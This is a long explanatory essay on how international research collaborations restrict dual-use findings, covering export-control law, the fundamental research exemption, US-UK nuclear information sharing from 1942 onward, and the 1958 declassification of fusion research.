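# Handling dual-use results inside multinational research collaborations

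## Dual-use results and the ways a joint project can restrict them

A dual-use result is a research finding that has an intended beneficial use but can also serve a harmful, military or competitive purpose. Countries that do research together have to decide whether to classify such findings, which partners can see them, and whether to publish them.

In late 2023, a group led from Microsoft was studying AI tools that design proteins. It found that these tools could rework proteins of concern so that the screening systems of DNA synthesis companies no longer caught them. Knowing about the gap helped every country whose companies make DNA to order, but it also helped anyone who wanted to evade screening. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, recounts in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) that the partners worked in confidence for ten months, wrote fixes and waited to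 publish until companies had widely adopted them. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The collaboration crossed borders. A later paper on the same problem, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), lists authors in the United States, Britain and Switzerland.

The partners had made three separate decisions: whether to look for weaknesses in the screening, who would know about them before they were fixed, and how much to publish. They chose to look, and they published only part of what they found. A project can make each decision independently. For example, it can do research that it never publishes, or publish a conclusion whose details only some of its members have seen. Some of these decisions are also easier to reverse than others. A project can stop an experiment or give more people access later, but it cannot recall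 a method once a reader abroad has it.

Writers disagree about what makes something dual-use. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Harris (2016) distinguished definitions based on the thing itself from those based on its use and users. European export law focuses on the thing itself, covering items, software and technology "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". A 2004 report of the US National Academy of Sciences instead contrasted legitimate use with bioterrorism, and a proposal from the University of Maryland also included accidents. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's guidance for universities, explains that a researcher's motives, funders, partners and purpose have no bearing on whether a result meets the technical threshold for control. Control lists can therefore omit findings that are plainly dangerous and include others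 that are harmless in the hands of everyone likely to read them.

AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims and respect the limits their developers intend, can produce dual-use results. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more dependably improves safety, but it also gives a company a better product and an army a better tool. Researchers call this side effect a capability externality, where capabilities are what a system can do, whatever purpose it is used for. Several governments might want to share such techniques because a failure in one country's systems could hurt the others, but each would also be giving a competitor something useful.

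### The instruments and who holds them

| Instrument | What it does | Who holds it | Decision it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Restricts information by law to cleared people who need it; declassification formally lifts the restriction | A national government | Access and publication |
| Export control | Requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad | National licensing authorities | Access by partners abroad; sometimes publication |
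| Deemed export rule | Treats the release of controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the country as an export | The US government | Access inside a laboratory |
| Funding conditions | Tie money to a civil purpose, a security check or limits on release | Whoever pays | Whether to do the work |
| Publication review | Checks a manuscript, before release, for information that should stay back | Funders, employers, governments | Publication |
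| Redaction | Removes selected details from a published document | Authors, sometimes at a government's request | Publication |
| Tiered access | Gives different groups different amounts of the same information under stated conditions | Whoever keeps the data | Access and publication |
| Intellectual property terms | Divide rights over what members bring and what the project creates (generated) | The members, by contract | Access and publication |

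Classification is the bluntest restriction, because a person without a clearance sees nothing. Export control affects ordinary laboratories more. Under EU law, describing controlled technology to someone outside the EU in an email, an upload or a telephone call counts as an export.

The controlled part of a paper is often small. For most categories of goods, the law covers only the information that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a listed level of performance. The European Commission gave the example of analogue-to-digital converter chips, which the list covers if they have a resolution of at least 16 bits and a sampling rate above 65 million samples a second. A document that explains how to reach that sampling rate, but not that resolution, is not controlled. Nuclear technology has a wider test, which covers any specific information "directly associated" with a listed item. The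 AI examples in the Commission's guidance are hardware (neural computers and neural network chips), and a method for training a safer model does not obviously resemble either.

American law also controls "deemed exports". Under *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), the dual-use rule administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The separate American rules for arms exports count every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. A researcher who was born Chinese and later became Canadian is therefore treated as Canadian under the dual-use rule, but as both Canadian and Chinese under the arms rules. BIS's *Deemed Exports*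 explains that the dual-use rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals, and that universities are among the usual applicants for licences. The EU regulation has no equivalent, so a visiting scientist may work with controlled technology in a European laboratory without a licence, unless national rules or sanctions prevent this. Taking the technology home does require a licence.

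Funders can restrict a project before any licensing office does. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021–27, funds only "research with an exclusive focus on civil applications". According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and disarmament, the Commission proposed in July 2025 that the 2028–34 programme should also support dual-use work. If this is adopted, a project that relies on its funder to exclude military aims would need its own rule.

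Contracts govern access to research as well as commercial terms. If a member keeps its background technology closed, its partners cannot understand any result that depends on it. Industrial sponsors often obtain the right to comment on a manuscript before release and to use the results exclusively for a time. The Commission's guidance lists a funder who wants the results to stay unpublished as a warning sign for universities.

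Authors themselves can redact a paper or give different readers different levels of access to it. The usual objection to redaction is that nobody can check a result with the working removed. Google's researchers addressed this problem in 2026, when they worked out that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind many cryptocurrencies with fewer resources than previously thought. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that one version of the attack would need fewer than 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. Google explained in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that it had consulted the US government. It withheld the circuits and instead released a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that let outsiders confirm the result without learning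 how to carry out the attack. This method works for claims that a computer can verify, but it is hard to see an equivalent for an experiment on a live virus.

Microsoft and its partners used tiered access instead. They deposited their data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, sorted by hazard from low-risk summaries up to the critical software. Scientists who want material beyond the published paper submit their name, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee decides whether to grant access. Approved users sign terms that include non-disclosure. The partners also provided for declassification once the risk subsides, a successor if IBBIS closes, and an endowment to fund the arrangement. This lets other scientists repeat and extend the work, which redaction alone would not allow. However, once approved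 users have the material, the signed terms are the main safeguard against their passing it on.

### The fundamental research exemption

Most academic science falls outside these controls, and in the United States the reason goes back to a dispute in the early 1980s. According to Physics Today, the government had used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Professional societies protested. Meanwhile, a National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring a good deal of American technology, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the loss.

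In September 1985, President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development. The products of federally funded fundamental research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and agencies were to use classification where national security required control. They had to consider classifying the work before awarding a grant and review their grants periodically afterwards. The directive was meant to prevent research from being unclassified but still restricted.

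Critics immediately noticed a gap in the directive. It rules out other restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", so it leaves room for export controls, which rest on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described academics' relief at the directive and then the loophole. Still, the policy has lasted. The Defense Department restated it in a 2008 memorandum and in a later one from Under Secretary Ashton Carter, who called classification "the only appropriate mechanism", as the Federation of American Scientists reported.

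The BIS rule *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* places technology from fundamental research outside export control if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. They are still considered free to publish if a sponsor checks that a paper does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets or delays it briefly to protect a patent, or if a federal laboratory follows its usual release procedures. However, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that they lose the exemption if they accept a requirement for sponsor or government approval to publish, or limits on the citizenship of the team (LBNL). If researchers themselves decide to withhold a result, it becomes subject to the export regulations, though whether it needs a licence depends on the technology and the destination.

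The EU exempts "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". It also exempts technology already in the public domain and the minimum information that a patent application needs. This is narrower than the American rule in two ways. American fundamental research includes applied work, and in the EU an intention to publish does not exempt results. Releasing controlled details that are not yet public requires a licence, even if the release is the publication itself.

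The European Commission suggested using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from NASA that runs from basic principles to a system in operation, to decide where basic research ends. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally qualify as basic research, levels 3 and 4 need case-by-case judgement, and anything higher does not qualify. SIPRI doubts that the scale will remain reliable as funders encourage research with military uses in view from the start, because even level 1 research can be intended for a weapon. The European Commission (2026) has since begun an overall evaluation of the regulation.

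Both systems favour openness, which creates a difficulty for projects that carefully restrict their results. Under the EU guidance, information is not in the public domain if the owner must approve each person who sees it, so an arrangement like the one at IBBIS cannot rely on that exemption. Restricting results has a similar effect in the United States. If the withheld method also appears on a control list, the project may need licences to share it with its own foreign members, whereas a group that had published the method from an American university would have needed none.

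### One manuscript under three laws

Suppose researchers in the United States, Germany and Britain write a paper on how to develop a type of signal analyser that is on the EU control list. Their countries' control lists overlap a good deal, because governments negotiate much of the content in multilateral export control regimes, but the exemptions match less closely.

The American author works at a university, has accepted no restrictions, and can publish without a licence. Under the rules that apply to the German author, the project is too applied to count as basic scientific research. The European Commission has considered a nearly identical case, in which a European researcher wants to publish an article in an American journal. A general EU authorisation covers exports of this technology to the United States, but the researcher cannot use it because they know the journal will make the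 article available worldwide. The researcher can instead cut the controlled passages, restrict access to them, or apply for an individual licence, which the Dutch government required for one of the 2012 bird flu papers. The British author answers to a third licensing authority because Britain has left the EU, and emailing a draft from Munich to Birmingham is an export, just as emailing it to Boston is.

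Replacing the British author with a French or Dutch one would still leave some differences. Héau (2025) found in *The EU Research Security Initiative* that a growing number of member states have added national controls on technologies such as quantum computers. Member states also disagree about whether and how the rules apply to files in cloud storage, where co-authors tend to keep drafts. Decisions on licences and enquiries can take from days to months.

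Since there is only one text, a refusal in any of the three countries can hold up the whole paper. The result may still be published if the American author produced the sensitive part and is willing to publish alone. The Commission recommends that partners specify in their agreement who must apply for a licence. A project that expects dual-use results would also want the agreement to cover what the other members may do if one government refuses.

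## Nuclear weapons knowledge: what the United States shared with allies and rivals

The United States, Britain and Canada built the first atomic bombs together during the Second World War, in what the Americans called the Manhattan Project. Britain was ahead at the start. In 1941 a group of its scientists concluded in the MAUD report that a uranium bomb was practical and that work on one could succeed by the end of 1943. *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball, 2007) describes how the report spurred President Franklin Roosevelt's science advisers into action. British and American scientists then exchanged results, and in June 1942 Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, agreed to share everything. They did not put the agreement in writing, so the Americans in charge of the project could be unaware of it or claim to be.

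### The wartime rule

By December 1942 the American work was moving from research to factories, which the US Army would build. A committee under Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime science, had to decide how much of this work to share with Britain. It explained its reasoning to senior officials in the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), now in the National Security Archive. The committee considered ending the exchange, exchanging everything, or giving information "only to the extent that it can be used now by the recipient". It recommended the last option, and Roosevelt approved it.

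The Americans would tell Britain nothing about the electromagnetic method of separating uranium, because Britain was not working on it. British scientists and American companies could talk freely about gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium by forcing a gas through porous barriers, because both were developing it. On plutonium and heavy water, the Americans would share scientific research but no plant designs. They would share nothing from the new bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

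The committee argued that allies' only reason to exchange military secrets was to help win the war they were both fighting. Britain had said it would not manufacture bomb material during the war, so it had no immediate use for knowing how. James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's close colleague, had made the same case in a letter the day before. Wellerstein (2012) reproduces the letter in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, and the committee's report repeats some of its sentences almost word for word. In one of them, Conant concedes a weakness in the rule: the line between research and development was "nebulous", and the same people often worked on both.

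The committee also considered the consequences of a complete break. Canada might withhold its uranium ore and heavy water. The Canadian plant would make half a ton of heavy water a month from the summer of 1943, but the committee expected American plants to make two to five tons a month by January 1944, so losing the Canadian supply would slow the project without crippling it. Losing the ore was a more serious worry. The committee expected that the British "would certainly be displeased", but did not think the break would be unfair to them.

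Britain disagreed with the rule, which applied to both sides even though only the United States was building factories. Britain was relying on the United States for the full-scale effort because it was short of men and materials, and this now disqualified it from learning how the factories worked. Churchill (1943), in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, also complained that the War Department was asking for news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs".

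Both governments were also thinking about the postwar period. Bush told Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins that nobody would receive information for "non-war or postwar matters". Yet Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, had told the Americans that Britain wanted the bomb mainly to restrain the Soviet Union after the war. The historian Robin Edmonds, quoted by Kimball, wrote that the Americans thought the British wanted to profit cheaply from an American enterprise, while the British thought the Americans wanted a military and industrial monopoly. When Churchill came to Washington in May 1943, he brought studies of whether Britain could build a bomb alone.

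### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt gave way, and he and Churchill signed a new agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. Under the terms in the Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or give third parties information about the project "except by mutual consent". Churchill also agreed to let the American president decide what industrial or commercial benefit Britain could have from the work after the war.

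The consent rule covered all information about the project, whoever had produced it, so each country needed the other's agreement to share even its own discoveries. This caused trouble in November 1944, when Hans von Halban, a physicist who had fled from France and joined the British effort, visited his former colleague Frédéric Joliot-Curie in newly liberated Paris. The British had allowed the trip, partly because of earlier promises to the French scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was furious. The rule worked more smoothly in August 1945, when the Americans sought British agreement before publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of the science behind the bomb. James Chadwick, the head of the British scientific mission, agreed with some reluctance.

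A Combined Policy Committee in Washington ran the partnership. It had three American members, two British and one Canadian, although Canada had not signed the agreement. The committee agreed the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled questions about what the agreement meant. Its members and their immediate technical advisers could see information on every part of the project. Scientists could exchange information fully with people in the other country who worked on the same part. Any exchange about the design and operation of large plants needed a special arrangement approved by the committee.

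Groves made good use of this last provision. His biographer Robert Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, argues that it gave Groves the language he needed to withhold information. Chadwick visited Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington State, only once, and other British scientists hardly saw it. But a British team went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that the 1942 rule had closed to them completely, and learned a great deal about plutonium there. Conant's worry about the line between research and development proved justified, because scientists designing a plutonium bomb had to understand plutonium, whatever the rules about factories.

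### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Quebec Agreement was meant to speed up the development of a wartime weapon, and it left open what would happen afterwards. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find an authenticated copy of the Hyde Park agreement and had to ask the British for a photocopy.

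President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. They soon disagreed about what it meant, as Arneson recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum apparently written for a summit in 1953. Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to help in restarting them. Truman replied that the promise covered basic science and did not oblige the United States to help build a plutonium plant. American officials were also uneasy about putting such a plant in Britain, which was exposed to attack. The new United Nations Charter also required members to register their treaties, so a new agreement would be hard to keep secret.

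The talks had broken down by the time Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The Act moved atomic energy from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered information about making atomic weapons, producing their explosive material and using that material for power. Such information was secret from the moment it existed, unless the Commission released it. The maximum penalty for passing it to another country with intent to harm the United States was death. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Act was the first American statute to establish a programme for restricting information.

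The Act made no exception for allies. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), as reproduced on the website The President and the Bomb, barred the sharing of even industrial information until there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive use. Congress passed the law without knowing about the Quebec Agreement, which it learned of only in 1947. Because Roosevelt had made his promises in secret, nobody in Congress could object when the new law overrode them. The quarrel over plutonium suggests that Truman would have restricted the exchange anyway, but after August 1946 he could not have restored it without going back to Congress.

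Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Its scientists had learned about the weapon at Los Alamos and about reactors at the joint laboratory in Canada, but it had little experience of the industrial plants. It built research reactors at Harwell in Oxfordshire, plutonium reactors at Windscale on the north-west coast and a gaseous diffusion plant at Capenhurst in Cheshire. Britain had to work out for itself much that the Americans already knew, and it did not test a bomb until October 1952.

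Soon after the war, British members of the Combined Policy Committee told their American counterparts that Britain would build a reactor and was considering large-scale plants, according to minutes published by the Office of the Historian. Yet when Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission learned in 1948 that British work was heading towards plutonium and weapons, he treated it as a discovery. In *British Plutonium Production*, Bush put "discovery" in quotation marks and told the secretary of defense that the British had kept to their agreements.

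Britain still had some leverage because the Combined Policy Committee also allocated uranium. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, but Britain accumulated more than it could use while the United States ran short. Washington therefore reopened negotiations in late 1947, and in January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed on a new arrangement, the *modus vivendi*. The United States obtained most of the available ore. Britain gained an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as each country's law allowed, but lost its veto over the use of the bomb because the *modus vivendi* superseded the Quebec Agreement. The exchange did not cover weapons, according to the 1948 press report *Britain, Canada, U.S. Share Atomic Secrets* (Papers Past). Arneson acknowledged that the United States was more restrictive in practice than Britain would have liked.

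### The declassification conferences

The United States, Britain and Canada could still coordinate the release of information they already had from the wartime project, since this did not require telling each other anything new. If one country published a secret that all three held, the others gained nothing by continuing to protect it. Their officials met in Washington in November 1947 for the first declassification conference, and had held six by the end of 1953.

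They built on an American system. In late 1945 Groves had asked a committee of scientists under Richard Tolman, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, to propose a policy for the project's files. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, the committee doubted that concealing scientific information could "in any long term contribute to the national security of the United States". But it accepted that some secrecy was unavoidable for the time being. It sorted information into three classes: what the government could release immediately, what it should release to serve public welfare and long-term security, and what it should keep secret for now. Basic physics was easier to release than the design of a production plant, and weapon designs stayed secret.

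A declassification guide turned these judgements into a list of topics. A reviewer could look up a manuscript's subject and see which details were open. Reviewers in the three countries used a common guide, so a physicist in Harwell and another in Chicago could expect the same answer. Such a guide would have made the signal analyser paper in the previous section much easier to clear for publication, although the common guide covered only one field and three friendly governments.

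The conferences could only recommend changes. Each government made the final decision about its own secrets, but heard the others' objections before releasing anything. According to Atomic Energy Commission minutes from the mid-1950s, the Commission approved the American delegates to the eighth conference and their terms of reference. The delegates discussed a draft guide with their British and Canadian counterparts, and recommendations to release or reclassify information followed. Before the conference, Commissioner Willard Libby argued that it would be unwise for the United States to declassify diffusion plant technology in advance.

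This worked best for wartime knowledge that all three countries held. It worked less well for later discoveries, because a delegate could not easily explain why a new method should stay secret without revealing something about it. The guide also did not help Britain build its plants, because topics still secret on the common list could not be exchanged unless they fell within the nine areas.

Delegates at the second conference, in September 1948, accepted that even perfect secrecy could not protect a scientific fact forever, because a competent enemy would eventually discover it independently. After that, secrecy would only slow down the countries that practised it and their friends. They soon had good reason to apply this principle. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. France already had a small research reactor, and Norway was building one, for which the Netherlands supplied uranium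 it had hidden from the Germans during the war. In February 1950 the fourth conference agreed to release all information about low-power research reactors. *Talks on Atom Secrets*, a newspaper report from that month held by Papers Past, gives the Soviet explosion as the reason for the review and adds that no rules would change until the three governments had heard the results.

Declassification could also be very selective. In February 1953 the United States released much of the technology of the calutron, a machine for electromagnetic separation, but withheld the design of some curved metal caps that prevented electrical discharges and had been one of the hardest parts to get right. The following month Jacob Kistemaker, a Dutch physicist building his own calutron, visited Harwell and saw caps of this kind on an older British machine. He had already arrived at a similar design, and the visit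 confirmed that he was on the right track. The British had developed their machine independently, so American classification did not apply to it, and a common guide could not close every gap of this kind.

### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, one of the British delegates at the 1947 conference, was a Soviet spy. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had gone to the United States with the British mission in 1943. He worked on gaseous diffusion in New York and then moved to Los Alamos, where he helped design the plutonium bomb. He passed details of the diffusion work and the bomb to the Soviet Union. After the war he became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, which made him an obvious choice to advise on what could be released. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who served as a secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, was also working for the Soviets.

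Fuchs's attendance at the conference probably mattered less than his years at Los Alamos, where he had already learned the most valuable secrets. Still, a draft guide is useful to a spy even if it contains no designs, because it lists what its owners think is worth hiding. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and British police arrested him on 2 February. The fourth conference opened a week later at Harwell, the laboratory where he had worked.

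Wellerstein writes that Conant's fear for secrecy "proved exactly correct", because the most significant of the wartime atomic spies had come with the British delegation. However, the British scientists, including Fuchs, also made major contributions to the bomb. Excluding them would not have kept Los Alamos secure, because two Americans there, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were also passing information.

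The restrictions on exchange had limited what any one person could learn and therefore betray. But Fuchs had moved from one restricted part of the project to another for good technical reasons, and his colleagues needed him to have the information he learned in each. Dividing information by topic offers little protection against someone whose work covers the most sensitive topics. The restrictions also did not reduce the political damage. The United States, Britain and Canada had been discussing a closer atomic partnership since 1949, and the talks collapsed after Fuchs's arrest.

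### The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement

Congress relaxed the 1946 Act gradually. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the United States to share some Restricted Data with other nations, but not weapon designs, if the president made a formal determination and Congress's atomic energy committee received notice. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let the United States tell allies enough about the size and effects of its weapons for them to plan and train, but Britain still could not learn how American engineers designed a warhead.

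By 1957 Britain had less need for American nuclear weapons information. It tested its first successful hydrogen bomb in November, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Sputnik had alarmed the US government, and President Dwight Eisenhower and the new British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed that their countries should pool more of their scientific effort. In July 1958 Congress changed the law again, allowing the United States to share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. They also declassified fusion research that year.

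The condition about substantial progress limited the spread of weapons, because under it American help could improve an existing arsenal but not create a new one. It also meant that the United States shared its designs only after Britain had spent more than a decade and a great deal of money developing its own. By then, withholding the American designs protected very little, and Britain had results to offer in return. Kimball likewise credits the Cold War and Britain's own bomb programme with changing American minds.

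The agreement is still in force. The US Department of Energy, in *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024), describes it as the most comprehensive arrangement of its kind that the United States has with any country. It covers atomic weapons, nuclear threat reduction and naval nuclear propulsion, a technology the two countries are also sharing with Australia under AUKUS. The governments have amended it ten times since 1958.

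The most recent amendment entered into force in November 2024. Its main effect was to remove the expiry date on transfers of nuclear materials and equipment, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The two governments had previously had to renew that part of the agreement. In 2004, for example, they extended it for ten years, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2004). The amendment also clarifies which levels and types of information the countries can exchange, and makes some of the naval propulsion provisions reciprocal.

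The agreement now explicitly addresses several questions that caused trouble in the 1940s. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, it sets out how the countries will protect shared information if they end the agreement. They will settle disagreements by consultation, without an outside body. Congress also knows about the arrangement this time, because the White House sent it the text of the amendment with a classified addendum.

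### Permissive action links

The United States has sometimes had reason to help its rivals too. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began installing PALs in the early 1960s, mainly because it worried about the weapons it kept in Europe, some of them at allied bases. A lock on a Soviet weapon would also make Americans safer by reducing the chance that a rogue officer could start a war.

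The Kennedy administration therefore let the Soviet Union know about PALs. John McNaughton, a senior lawyer at the Defense Department, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962, and American scientists discussed it with Soviet colleagues. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary that treats PALs as a precedent for AI, says that the United States shared the technology. On the public record, though, the Americans seem to have explained the purpose and general principle of the locks but not how to build the circuits, which Soviet engineers could design themselves once their government wanted them.

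China and Pakistan received less. In the 1990s China asked for help with PALs, and the Clinton administration refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to secure its nuclear sites, but decided not to give it PALs.

One explanation is that PALs had become harder to share safely. The early ones were fairly simple, but engineers later built them deep into the warhead, so that tampering with the lock would disable the weapon. Detailed advice on how to do this could reveal how American warheads work. In Pakistan's case, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, was another obstacle. It prohibits the five nuclear powers it recognises, which include the United States and China, from helping any other country make nuclear weapons, and officials worried that supplying PALs could count as help. Pakistan also worried that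 an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons.

RAND puts more weight on relationships. It argues that a history of contact made it easier for American and Soviet experts to cooperate, while the lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise favoured it. This is plausible, but three cases are too few to show how much contact mattered. The Soviet Union also asked for less detail, at a time when the locks were simpler, and it already had a large arsenal. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did have some contact in the 1990s, but China still did not get the locks.

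American officials also feared that PALs would make Pakistan's weapons more dangerous, because leaders who were confident that nobody could use a weapon without permission might keep more of them ready to fire. This objection would apply even if the lock revealed nothing about American warheads. It would also have applied to the Soviet Union in 1962, but Soviet missiles could already reach American cities, and the Kennedy administration judged that better control over them was worth having.

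## Fusion research: declassification in 1958 and the rules of ITER

In 1958, the year the United States agreed to share weapon designs with Britain, both countries and the Soviet Union declassified most of their research on controlled fusion. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest reaction to start uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, but even this needs temperatures of around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons, and contact with a solid wall would cool it at once. The particles carry an electric charge, so magnetic fields can hold them away from the walls, an approach called magnetic fusion. The leading design is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets, which Soviet scientists developed in the 1950s.

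### From secrecy to the 1958 Geneva conference

Fusion also powers the hydrogen bomb. According to a history of the field by the IAEA (2008), the United Nations' nuclear agency, only the three countries working on hydrogen bombs had the knowledge to pursue fusion energy seriously, and they classified the energy research because it was so close to the weapons work. A working reactor would also produce many neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium for bombs. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the research secret from the start. The American programme, Project Sherwood, officially began in 1951 at four laboratories, and British and Soviet programmes began the same year.

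Secrecy made rumours hard to dismiss. In 1951 President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that a physicist working for him had achieved a controlled release of energy at millions of degrees. The claim was false, but it spurred on both the American and Soviet programmes.

The first major disclosure came from the Soviet Union. When its leaders, Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin, visited Britain in April 1956, they brought Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear programme. Kurchatov lectured to about 300 physicists at the Harwell laboratory. He described pinch experiments, in which a strong current through a gas creates a magnetic field that squeezes it. The gas had given off neutrons, a possible sign of fusion, but he acknowledged that many of the results still needed explaining.

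His audience learned little new physics, because British and American scientists had been following very similar lines, according to *60 years ago*, a history of the lecture published by ITER, the international fusion project now under construction in France. But they now knew that their governments were hiding results from a rival that already had its own. TIME's report on the lecture, *Soviet-Controlled Fusion*, noted that the US Atomic Energy Commission still kept the whole subject "rigidly secret" and that the British programme was also secret. In the House of Commons on 2 May, an MP named Warbey asked whether Britain could now publish equivalent information (Hansard, *HC Deb 02 May 1956 vol 552 c395*). Some American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was trying to trick naive physicists into revealing secrets.

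The Atomic Energy Commission debated declassification in September 1956. According to the minutes, *Meeting No. 1228* (1956), Harold Vance said declassification was meant to bring in more scientists, which would raise the chance of a major discovery or shorten the time to a working reactor. He and Willard Libby both thought that releasing less than the staff had proposed would not achieve this. Libby argued that the United States could release basic science and still protect process technology, as it had when the Smyth Report described the theory of gaseous diffusion in 1945.

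Lewis Strauss, the chairman, asked whether that release had improved the American diffusion process. Libby believed it had. Strauss replied that the Russians had probably used the same information to develop their own process, so he was not certain the release had been desirable. Both men could have been right about diffusion, but Strauss's objection was weaker for fusion, because Kurchatov had just shown that Soviet scientists had reached much the same point without American help.

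The commissioners voted three to one, with Strauss against, to propose a joint classification guide to Britain. Under the guide, the two countries would release basic technical information unless it was critically important for developing a reactor, and would release reactor technology only if it was not critical. If the British rejected these principles, the United States would take no further steps towards declassification. If they wanted to release more, the commissioners would meet again. Vance had heard that the British atomic authority was divided, and thought it might prefer to release less. The two countries could not yet exchange their secret fusion results, because the agreement allowing this had not taken effect.

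The US Energy Department's list of past declassification decisions, *RDD-8*, records that in 1955 the United States had admitted only that Project Sherwood existed, where its scientists worked and that it concerned reactions between hydrogen isotopes. In 1957 it released a good deal of plasma theory and its pinch experiments from before 1 May 1956, a cut-off just after Kurchatov's lecture. It still withheld any method of heating plasma that was "a significant step on the road" to a reactor. The results most worth discussing with other scientists were therefore the most likely to remain secret.

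A British mistake helped the case for openness. In January 1958, as Britain and the United States jointly published some of their results, Harwell announced that its ZETA machine had probably produced fusion. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters that he was "90 per cent certain". Newspapers compared the achievement favourably with Sputnik, but the neutrons taken as evidence of fusion turned out to have another source. ITER's *Sixty years ago* describes the episode as showing why fusion research had to come out of secrecy. Secrecy had limited the number of people who could have caught the mistake before the announcement, though it had not caused the mistake by itself.

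On 30 August 1958, two days before a United Nations conference on atomic energy opened in Geneva, the British and American delegations announced that they were completely declassifying their fusion programmes. Strauss, who had voted against a more modest plan two years earlier, made the announcement for the United States. *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quoted the two governments' warning that useful power might still take "many years' sustained effort". The governments expected declassification to make that goal easier to reach.

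About 5,000 scientists from 67 countries came to Geneva. They submitted more than 100 papers on fusion, including 65 from the United States, 14 from the Soviet Union and nine from Britain. The United States shipped four fusion machines there for a $4.5 million exhibition. Visitors found that the rival programmes had chosen similar approaches and had similar trouble keeping the plasma stable. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet experiments, said that discussing the results internationally mattered more than any of the separate investigations, which had not brought a reactor much closer.

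The governments were more willing to release their fusion results because these were so far from being useful. In *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion*, a history based on European archives, Curli (2022) cites a report from Geneva by Felice Ippolito, who ran the Italian nuclear research committee. Ippolito observed that the Soviet delegates were "open" about fusion but "tight" about every other nuclear subject, and that leading scientists thought fusion was still at a "university stage". Curli also emphasises the political benefits, since both sides wanted a safe field in which to show they could cooperate.

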